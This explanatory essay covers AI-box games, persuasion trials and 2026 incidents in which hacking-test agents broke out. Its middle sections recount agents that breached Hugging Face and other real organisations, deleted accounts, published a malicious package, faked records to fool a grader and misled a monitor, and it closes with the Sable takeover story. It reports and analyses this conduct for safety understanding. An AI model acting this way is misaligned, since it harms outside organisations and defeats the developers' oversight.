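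The gatekeeper may refuse for any reason or none, but has to keep talking and can't ask anyone else for advice. The AI player decides how any test within the story turns out. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI can produce a working one. If the gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead a week.

Yudkowsky won both games in 2002. People then offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He played three more games, winning one and losing two, and stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

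The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky did not want readers to see a winning argument and decide it would never have worked on them. Secrecy also frees the AI player to use tactics that would be embarrassing in public.

### What a human playing the AI can show

When Yudkowsky played a superintelligence, he could use only arguments that he could think of, just like a novelist writing about one. His two losses are poor evidence that a box would hold a real superintelligence. His wins are more informative, because they show that even a human could change the minds of at least some people who thought they could always say no.

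Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and five games are too few to show how often gatekeepers would release the AI. Even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, three releases out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But Yudkowsky chose the first two because they were confident that a box could contain an AI, and the others were curious enough to risk a lot of money.

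Other people have played since. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, Tuxedage reports winning once as the gatekeeper and once as the AI, and says that getting out is much easier than most people assume. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a losing gatekeeper's account.

Critics of the experiment object that a player who releases the AI loses only a game, while a real gatekeeper might endanger everyone and would be more careful. But a real gatekeeper would also have more to gain. A player who wants to win can ignore an imaginary cure for cancer, but someone with a sick child might find a real one very hard to refuse. Nobody knows which difference matters more.

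Because the games are secret, outsiders also can't tell whether a gatekeeper gave in for a reason that would not apply to a real AI. For example, a gatekeeper who worries about AI might lose deliberately so that the public takes the danger seriously. The ban on real-world inducements seems to stop the AI player from suggesting this, but outsiders can't check that the rule was followed without a transcript, and the gatekeeper could think of the idea unprompted. One proposed compromise is for a trusted third party to read the transcript and report whether the game was a fair test.

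The rules also let one gatekeeper decide alone, which a sensible laboratory would not allow. Requiring three people to agree would make release harder, just as requiring a call back made fraud harder at the accountant's firm. Yudkowsky listed a committee of gatekeepers as a possible variant but never ran one. In other ways, his rules make escape harder than it would be in reality. A real AI could hide an escape route in a useful gift or persuade a night janitor who has a phone, but neither would count as a win in the game.

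### Frontier models against champion debaters

In an October 2023 post, reproduced in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman predicted that AI would be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He may have meant that AI would be more persuasive than an average person, or than the best human persuaders. Neither ability would show that AI could get a wary person to act against their own interest, which is much closer to outwitting them.

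The newest trials compare AI with ordinary people and experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people recruited online. In the main experiments, each person rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a human or an AI arguing for that position, without knowing which, and rated their agreement again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

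Every group of human persuaders except the ordinary people competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies they thought they could argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The table shows how far each group moved people compared with the non-political chat, and how many points further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Number | Average shift | AI's lead |
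|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems, which included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, moved people by about 13 points. No individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for luck.

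The debaters' coaching consisted of eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions, and see how far each of their conversations had moved the other person and what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they made about 50% more factual claims, but their gain in persuasiveness was small enough to be due to chance.

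Slowing the AI down worked much better. An elite debater typically took 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly human speed and length, it did as well as the coached debaters. In Bostrom's terms, the AI had an advantage in speed rather than quality, a little like Watson's advantage with the buzzer. The rules may have increased this advantage, because they kept the humans from pasting in prepared answers or typing while the other person was typing. Even without its speed, the AI tied with some of the world's best debaters, and nobody would slow it down outside an experiment.

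### What a 13-point shift means

A 13-point shift would move someone who rates a policy at 40 to 53, from slightly against to slightly in favour. But 13 is an average, and it would be the same whether all 100 listeners moved 13 points or 26 of them moved 50 points and the rest did not move.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found that, of every 100 people who initially opposed a policy, 48 supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 after talking to a human. The AI won over about 16 more people per 100 than a human persuader would, though some of them may have needed to change their views only slightly to switch sides.

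Most of the effect had worn off when the researchers asked participants the same questions again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

In a final experiment, canvassers from a British fundraising firm that had collected for Save the Children for seven years competed with Claude Opus 4.6 to raise money for the charity. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7p, and talking to Claude raised it by 21p. The effect had disappeared about four and a half months later, when participants received another £1. Canvassers normally ask for money in person, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is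 much easier than agreeing to a monthly payment.

These results show that AI can be more persuasive than ordinary people, and than some of the best human persuaders, when the humans are strangers to their audience and have to type. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, and people might listen more to a friend or their own doctor than to any of these.

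### Why the models persuade

Earlier experiments help explain the models' success. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 language models. The study shows which changes made a model more persuasive and whether they made it less accurate. It does not show how the models compare with people, because the comparison group had no persuasive conversation.

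| Change to the model | Effect on persuasion | Effect on share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to give facts and evidence | +2.3 points | 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o |
| Picking the reply that a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 points for open models | Down 2 points |
| The developer's later training of GPT-4o | +3.5 points | Down 13 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 points | Up, if later training is the same |
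| Information about the listener | +0.4 points | |

Picking replies this way was especially useful for a small model with 8 billion parameters, which became about as persuasive as the much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive system without a frontier model, and so avoid any safeguards that model's developer had added.

The successful changes usually increased the number of checkable factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down. Slowing the AI also shortened its messages, so this does not prove that the claims themselves persuaded people. Listeners may take a long list of facts as a sign of a strong case, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument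 that matters to them.

Accuracy probably fell because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly and it became no more persuasive. But in the 2026 experiments, people whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to suspect lying.

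Many people had expected personal information to matter more. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4 for about ten minutes. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

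With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of a participant agreeing more with the opposing side by 81% compared with an ordinary human opponent. Odds of 1.81 to 1 mean that GPT-4 was more persuasive in 64% of comparisons that did not end in a tie. Without the information, its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Salvi and colleagues first concluded that personal details made GPT-4 more persuasive, but in *Author Correction* (2026) they reported a calculation error. The difference between GPT-4 with and without the details could also be due to chance.

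GPT-4 wrote less than the human debaters in that study, because its instructions limited it to a sentence or two at each stage. Without personal information, it did about as well as humans, which is therefore similar to the result for the slowed-down AI in 2026.

### Persuading people against their own interest

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily harm them, and may help if the new opinion is better supported. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which works by deceiving them. The political trials involved both, since listeners could inspect the reasons but could not reliably spot the false ones.

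In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people for a quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, so they lost out when they believed a wrong one. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

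| Who the quiz taker talked to | Correct when the persuader was truthful | Correct when the persuader was deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 70% | 70% |
| A human | 78% | 62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |

When arguing for the wrong answer on 100 questions, Claude caused about 15 extra mistakes and a human persuader caused about eight. Each extra mistake counts as outwitting, since the quiz takers were trying to answer correctly. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 also misled people more than the human persuaders in the original experiment had.

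The quiz takers were only slightly wary. They knew that their partner might be an AI and that its advice might not be helpful. They also became harder to persuade as the quiz went on. Claude's lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. After people had stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they chose Claude's answer 60% of the time instead of 73%. People who had stayed that sure while a human argued for the wrong answer did not become noticeably more resistant.

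That resistance would be less useful against a swindler, who needs the accountant to say yes only once and then disappears. But a quiz taker has only a small prize to lose, and no colleague or company rule that might interrupt the conversation. The opponents in the AI-box games were much more determined, but the persuader was human. None of these trials tests a frontier model against someone who has a lot to lose and knows the model is trying to deceive them, so they leave open whether AI can reliably persuade such a person.

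### Persuasion outside experiments

Tadepalli argues that AI's success in these studies has not carried over to the real world because AI can win an argument but cannot make anyone listen. Participants in the 2026 experiments talked politics with a stranger for about 14 minutes because they were paid to, whereas a voter can delete an unwanted political message in a second.

Linch's assessment for the research organisation Forethought, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026), defines persuasion more broadly to include building relationships, attracting attention and changing what a whole society takes for granted. Linch's best guess is that AI is between a typical person and a typical professional by that standard, mainly because it has had so little visible effect on the world.

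Small visible effects are weaker evidence that AI persuasion is weak when the persuaders want to stay hidden. Linch describes an experiment in which researchers from Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to dispute them. The accounts changed more minds than about 98% of the human users. One account posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The other users learned about the experiment only after it had ended, when the researchers told the moderators. However, these users had come to the forum willing to change their minds, unlike most targets of persuasion.

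### Agents that bargain for their owners

In bargaining, each side knows that the other wants a better price. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which AI agents traded on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they would sell and what they might buy, and every agent had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone, and one bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. In the market whose results were honored, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees handed over the goods.

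Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market to compare models. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and bought it for $2.45 less, differences of 12% to 13% on an average price of about $20. The average employee took part in about five deals in the real market, which suggests that having the weaker agent would cost someone around $14. Opus also completed about two more deals per person. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect.

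People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 on average and Opus's 4.05. Anthropic showed participants their results from all four markets without telling them which model had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, but chance could easily explain the split. Some may have cared more about which items they got than about a few dollars.

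In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, while Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65 in another version of the market. An owner who knew the buyer would pay $65 would presumably have refused $38. This is a mild case of outwitting, although the agent that got the worse deal was another AI, and its owner could not object before the sale.

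## AI agents that broke out of tests in 2026

AI systems in the persuasion and bargaining trials did what researchers asked. But in several tests of hacking ability in 2026, AI agents went beyond their instructions and broke into the computers of companies that had nothing to do with the tests. The agents' developers found out days or months later. These are the closest real cases so far to machines outmanoeuvring the people who built them, though only some of the agents tried to hide anything.

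### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Developers test how well new models can hack so that they know which safeguards to add before release. In July 2026 OpenAI gave its agents a set of 898 hacking tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to use a specific software weakness to retrieve a secret text, the "flag". Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking, to measure what they could do without them.

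Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any of the company's own models. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered they could leave notes for one another in a store of software they all used. They also found a way onto the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the incident for METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and about 5% ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

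*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents had a method for working out the flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks. But some of them had read the research paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the marking program would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but the agents spent the next few days trying to get around one.

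This eventually led them to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login details that someone had left exposed on the internet, and by the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents joined in. OpenAI (2026) first said that they were after the answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues found that most were more interested in how the marking program worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 gave this as a reason, although 89 also hoped to find solutions or records of earlier attempts.

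Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used four accounts on other online services.

The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One agent with a large computing budget handed out hundreds of assignments. Others asked agents whose budgets had nearly run out to run experiments that would probably make those agents fail their own tasks. One agent with plenty of budget left was reluctant to end its run for such an experiment, but gave in after others urged it to "SACRIFICE_FINAL_NOW". Another paused because attacking Hugging Face was outside its task. It continued after a second agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline.

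In one exchange, the agents were more careful about persuading people than they had been about breaking into a company's servers. One agent, which had gained access to an email account, suggested sending the owner of a private dataset a polite request for permission to use it. A second agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first dropped the idea.

### What OpenAI's agents tried to hide

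The agents tried to hide their cheating, but mainly from the marking program rather than from people. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined contain false entries, in which the agent appears to run one command but runs another. All the examples they found were small trials that were easy to spot. In their written reasoning, the agents said they were trying to fool the marking program.

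This would have been an incomplete way to deceive people, because frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's records included that text. The agents discussed cheating in it without disguising it.

The agents rarely tried to mislead people, and their clearest attempts were aimed at Hugging Face. For example, some agents gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. But no agent told a person what was going on, and at most six considered it.

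Wijk and colleagues are cautious about these findings. They spent six days at OpenAI and had far more text than they could read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although it was one of the models involved in the attack. They did not catch it lying but cannot rule out that it did. They also note that skilful falsification would be harder to detect than the crude examples they found. Their evidence is therefore good on what the agents did openly but weaker on whether any of them hid something well.

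### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July. Two days later, two members of Congress cited it in a bill, which is described in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 records of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic found a fourth case in August.

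All four incidents happened in exercises built by an outside firm, Irregular. In each exercise, the model was told to retrieve a flag from a fictional target and that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. The instructions set no limits on where it could look.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag at the fictional company and came across a real company with almost the same name. In its reasoning, it described the company's website and users as real but treated them as part of the exercise. It downloaded users' data and deleted an account. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run and interrupted the model with questions. The model said yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had permission to access the system, but always conceded that it had none when asked who had given permission.

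One exercise shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model searched for the machine, concluded that the internet it had reached was a replica, and broke into an unrelated system. Much later, it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of replays, so the original stop may have been luck.

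In the fourth case, in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 made its own target unreachable by mistake. The model tried to abandon the task, but the command didn't work. It tried seven more times during the run. It also broke into another organisation's computer and read one person's private information.

Anthropic was most concerned about Claude Mythos 5. According to documents in its exercise, the fictional company's staff would install a certain program from PyPI, a public software library. No such program existed, so the model set out to publish a malicious one under that name. It needed an email address to register, and it spent hundreds of steps looking for a phone number and for money to pay for one before it found a free email service and published the program. Fifteen real systems installed it, and one leaked a password that the model used to enter a security company's database.

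Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that publishing the program on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September, examined how seriously to take that belief. During the run, the model interpreted about 1% of what it saw as a sign that the internet was real. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, interpreted 79% of it that way.

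Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model committed to the plan, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only a flat statement that the site was real reliably stopped it from publishing there. Even then, it looked for a simulated site to use instead in 22% of replays.

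These findings changed Anthropic's view. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misalignment, because the models had apparently thought they were attacking simulations. In September it called the models' behaviour misaligned and said it should not have relied so heavily on their stated beliefs. It faulted them for biased reasoning about whether targets were real and for recklessness in pursuing a task. It found no attempt to conceal anything, evade oversight or work with other agents.

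Other developers, including Meta and Google, have had similar cases. The UK's AI Security Institute also saw Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions in a separate test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR counted 44 incidents in which developers' agents escaped from tests, faked results or acted against users' intentions.

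### Concealment and reckless persistence

An agent that conceals its actions is trying to stop people from finding out about them, as a swindler does. A recklessly persistent agent keeps working on its task despite the harm it may do, whether or not anyone is watching, like a delivery driver who speeds past a school to finish a round. The driver may do more harm than the swindler, but a police officer at the roadside can see the speeding.

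| Agents | What their reasoning said about the target | Hiding from the developer | What ended the intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Real and outside the task | False records, aimed at a marking program | Many runs stopped; Hugging Face shut out the rest |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Real, but part of the exercise | None found | It lost access |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | None found | Its session ran out of time |
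| Anthropic's research model | Simulated, then real | None found | It stopped itself |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | None found | It used up its budget |

All these agents had the means to act, one requirement for outwitting someone. They differed more in whether they modeled an opponent and planned for its responses. Anthropic's models often reasoned about what the exercise's author intended, as a crossword solver does, but they did not plan for Anthropic trying to stop them.

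Mythos 5 tried to trick its target's staff into installing a program without knowing what was in it, but no one was fooled as planned. Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new programs to inspect them.

OpenAI's agents came closer to outwitting an overseer. They had a detailed idea of how the marking program would judge them, prepared false evidence for it, and shared what they learned. But their idea was wrong, and the effort didn't improve their scores. They paid much less attention to the engineers at OpenAI and Hugging Face who could cut off their access. When one agent lost access to a system, it reasoned that the service might be overloaded and decided to wait.

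A model's reckless reasoning can mislead an overseer even when the model isn't trying to. When Anthropic ran one of its monitoring programs on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the actions, the monitor flagged about half.

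Some evidence also suggests that Mythos 5 was not entirely frank. During replays, Anthropic asked the model whether its actions might do real harm. The model acknowledged that they might 13% of the time, but 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note. Anthropic regards the effect as modest. The difference could mean that the model was holding something back, or only that the wording of a question affects the answer.

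### Strategic ability or poor test security?

The Hugging Face incident can look like an early sign of strategic ability, because hundreds of agents divided up the work, anticipated a check and tried to defeat it. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have, even with much more time. The software developer Willison (2026) calls the attack very sophisticated. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot" and says agents can now work around technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody directed.

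Others see mainly a failure to secure the tests. Ross McKerchar, who writes for the security company Sophos, calls the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story". In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, he draws the same lesson from Anthropic's first three cases. Those cases support him well, because the models used an internet connection that people had left open and got into systems by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords.

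OpenAI's agents had to find previously unknown flaws to get out, so poor security explains less of what they did. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, many on impossible tasks, without the monitoring it used elsewhere. It later found that a model's tendency to attack OpenAI's systems during this test could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software ordinary ChatGPT users get.

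Giving agents a way to stop may also help. Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end a broken exercise without penalty. In replays from the point where its target disappeared, the model always ended the exercise within four steps.

The two explanations are compatible. Poor security explains why the agents could reach outside systems, but not why 700 agents organised themselves once they had done so. OpenAI suspects they carried over habits from training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. Anthropic's cases involved little strategy. Mythos 5 was inventive about getting an email address, but its main fault was that it did not stop.

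The agents also had narrow goals. Nearly all of them were trying to pass a test, although some of OpenAI's agents began collecting passwords and access simply because these might be useful to the group. A few agents read the messages, judged the attack unethical and refused to take part.

### How long the developers took to notice

OpenAI had several warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training, and another reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed both kinds of behaviour later that month. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed the shared software store, but the people who dealt with the crash did not know how significant the earlier behaviour was. Security staff fixed a flaw they knew about and rebuilt the store, which also erased the agents' notes.

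Testing resumed, and by 8 July agents were exchanging notes and using the internet again. These agents were new runs with no access to the old notes. They found another gap without having seen the first one closed, so they were not quite adapting to a defender's move.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion much sooner. The main break-in began on 11 July. The company detected the agents largely with its own AI tools and had shut them out by the 13th. Many of the agents had already stopped on the 12th, probably because something unrelated ended their runs. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without saying whose agents were responsible.

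OpenAI did not get an alert of its own until 19 July, eight days after the break-in began. By then, agents had turned back to OpenAI's systems and gained full control of a group of its research computers. OpenAI connected the agents to the Hugging Face attack on 20 July. It says its current monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Anthropic's cases went unnoticed for longer. Anthropic started looking on 23 July and found the first three the next day, the earliest of which dated from April. Its search missed the January case because it did not cover the relevant records. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in the first report, and neither had detected anything.

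The agents outwitted OpenAI for at least 11 days in July, since it would have stopped them if it had understood what they were doing. But they faced little opposition, because for most of that time nobody at OpenAI was watching them. When people did look, they usually found the problem within a day or two. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months even though they hid nothing, and Anthropic's search worked quickly because the models had left full records of what they did.

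## The argument that a superintelligence would defeat humanity

Hugging Face shut OpenAI's agents out of its servers about two days after the main break-in began. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, argue that nobody could do the same to a superintelligence. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally.

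### The story of Sable

Part of the book is a story about an invented AI called Sable. According to SuperSummary's study guide, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a company called Galvanic has just finished training Sable and sets it some mathematics problems overnight, on 200,000 specialised AI chips. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of words. According to a passage in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, if each list were worth one English word, a person would need 14,000 years to think as much.

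After an hour, Sable's way of thinking has changed so much that Galvanic's monitoring can no longer recognise a plan to escape. Sable knows that Galvanic will train it further on whatever thinking solved the problems, so it repeats certain thoughts while it works. The training then builds those thoughts into all its later copies. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis but doesn't, because a proof would attract attention.

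Galvanic then sells Sable to large companies, and the copies there begin to work together. They steal Sable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and run an unmonitored copy on 2,000 chips. Sable can't yet redesign itself without risking its goals, so it breaks into Galvanic and replaces a smaller public model with one that suits its plan. It uses that model to earn money, befriend lonely people and influence lobbyists, while other copies sabotage rival AI projects.

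Sable designs a virus to weaken people by giving them twelve types of cancer. It still depends on human workers, so its public model then works out treatments, which let Sable choose whom to save. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots later replace the missing workers. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns how to improve itself safely and becomes a superintelligence. It builds molecular factories that copy themselves, and its power stations produce so much heat that the oceans boil.

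Yudkowsky and Soares predict only the ending. On the book's website, in *Why did you pick this setup?*, they write that every detail is another opportunity for the story to be wrong, and that the arguments earlier in the book carry the case. They sketch other openings too. In one of them, AI spreads gradually through the economy and people patch each problem as it appears, until one ordinary Tuesday the machines become able to take over if they try. They made Sable's rise especially slow so that readers could follow it, as they explain in *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?*

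### The argument without the story

Without Sable, the argument has four premises:

1. Someone builds a system that plans better than people in nearly every domain.
2. The system's aims conflict with people's.
3. It can turn its planning ability into enough resources to overcome opposition.
4. People cannot correct it or shut it down in time.

If all four are true, the system gets what it wants at people's expense. The book predicts extinction rather than a milder defeat because a system that didn't care about people would eventually use the land and energy they need to live. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) repeats the book's comparison with orangutans, whose forests people clear without wishing them harm.

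In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book, Kraus (2025) reports that Yudkowsky once told a *New York Times* columnist that his own chance of being killed by AI was 99.5%. To be that confident, someone would have to give the premises an average probability of about 99.9%, with each probability assuming that the earlier premises are true. At 90% each, the conclusion has a probability of 66%, and at 70% each, 24%. Kraus considers the 99.5% estimate premature but adds that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

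### How much better than people could a machine plan?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that machines can far surpass people at most tasks that matter. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025, and they defend it in a newsletter of the same name. They think few real-world tasks reward enormous amounts of calculation as chess does. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest.

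They suspect that teams of good forecasters already come close to the smallest error anyone could achieve with the available information. A common measure of error is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, given everything anyone could know. The best possible forecast is then 70%, which has an expected score of 0.21. A forecast of 60% has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse.

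The writer Scott Alexander replied that evolution never selected people for the best possible Brier score, so it would be surprising if they had reached it. Narayanan and Kapoor say this misses their point, because they count training and tools, including AI, as part of human ability. Better AI would improve people's forecasts too. That seems a fair way to compare forecasters, but a takeover might not require unusually good forecasts, since a swindler who can call a thousand accountants doesn't have to predict which five will pay.

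The prediction about persuasion looks weaker. AI has out-argued champion debaters, and Claude talked quiz takers into more costly mistakes than human persuaders did. But those persuaders were not professionals, and the quiz takers had little to lose, so the prediction could still prove right.

The Intrinsic Perspective's *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* offers another reason to expect modest gains, which is that many real problems have no easy solution for a cleverer mind to find. The hero of the television series *Doctor Who* can always think his way out of trouble because the writers give him a way out. Many real problems probably do lack an easy solution, but people are not good at telling which ones. For example, most experts did not expect number theory to help with Erdős's question about points on a flat surface until a machine used it.

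A very large lead would probably have to come from AI improving AI. Bostrom expresses the speed of improvement as a fraction, which Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, explains in a review of *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = *O* / *R*

Here *O* is the effort that goes into improving the system, and *R*, which Bostrom calls recalcitrance, is the difficulty of improving it further. Once the system does most of this work itself, *O* rises with its intelligence. If *R* stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and growth is steady. If *R* rises with the square of intelligence, improvement slows down even as the system puts in more effort. (All this assumes that a single number can represent intelligence.)

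Sceptics mostly expect *R* to rise. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* that good ideas become harder to find. Economists have estimated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. A company that could copy its AI researchers might easily supply 18 times as many, but the copies would also need chips for their experiments. Even Ray Kurzweil, a famous AI optimist, told Kelly that each new level of ability requires exponentially more computing and complexity.

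The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in 2008, objects for a different reason: he thinks intelligence consists of many separate skills, so no single advance would improve them all, and one project is unlikely to get far ahead of the rest of the world. Brundage also quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who suggested in 2015 that AI research might hit a wall of complexity. Bengio has since signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so he evidently no longer counts on complexity to keep people safe.

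These doubts weaken the case for a sudden leap more than they weaken the story, because Sable cripples humanity before it learns to improve itself.

### Would its aims conflict with ours?

Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model does well in training, rather than writing its aims into it line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured people who sought out energy-rich food and so left us enjoying sweetness. People later invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. An AI that learned to win people's approval might likewise end up wanting something that only resembled approval, and pursue it once it had more options.

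Kraus points out that evolution had no engineers who could pause the process, test the results and make changes. AI companies can do all of that, and they also have to sell useful products and obey the law. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises than evolution produced, but it's less reassuring about aims that show up only in situations nobody has tested.

The 2026 incidents partly support both sides. The agents pursued their tasks far beyond what their developers wanted, but they were trying to pass tests rather than to gain control over people. Bostrom would reply that almost any aim gives a system reasons to protect itself and acquire resources, because both make success more likely. Some of OpenAI's agents did collect passwords in case they became useful. But when Anthropic gave its research model a way to end a broken exercise without penalty, the model always took it, which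 suggests that its persistence depended partly on its instructions.

Even if a machine's aims matched its owner's perfectly, the owner could use it to defeat most other people. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first country or company with a superintelligence to control it and overpower everyone else. These supporters accept something like the third and fourth premises but reject the second.

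### From planning to power

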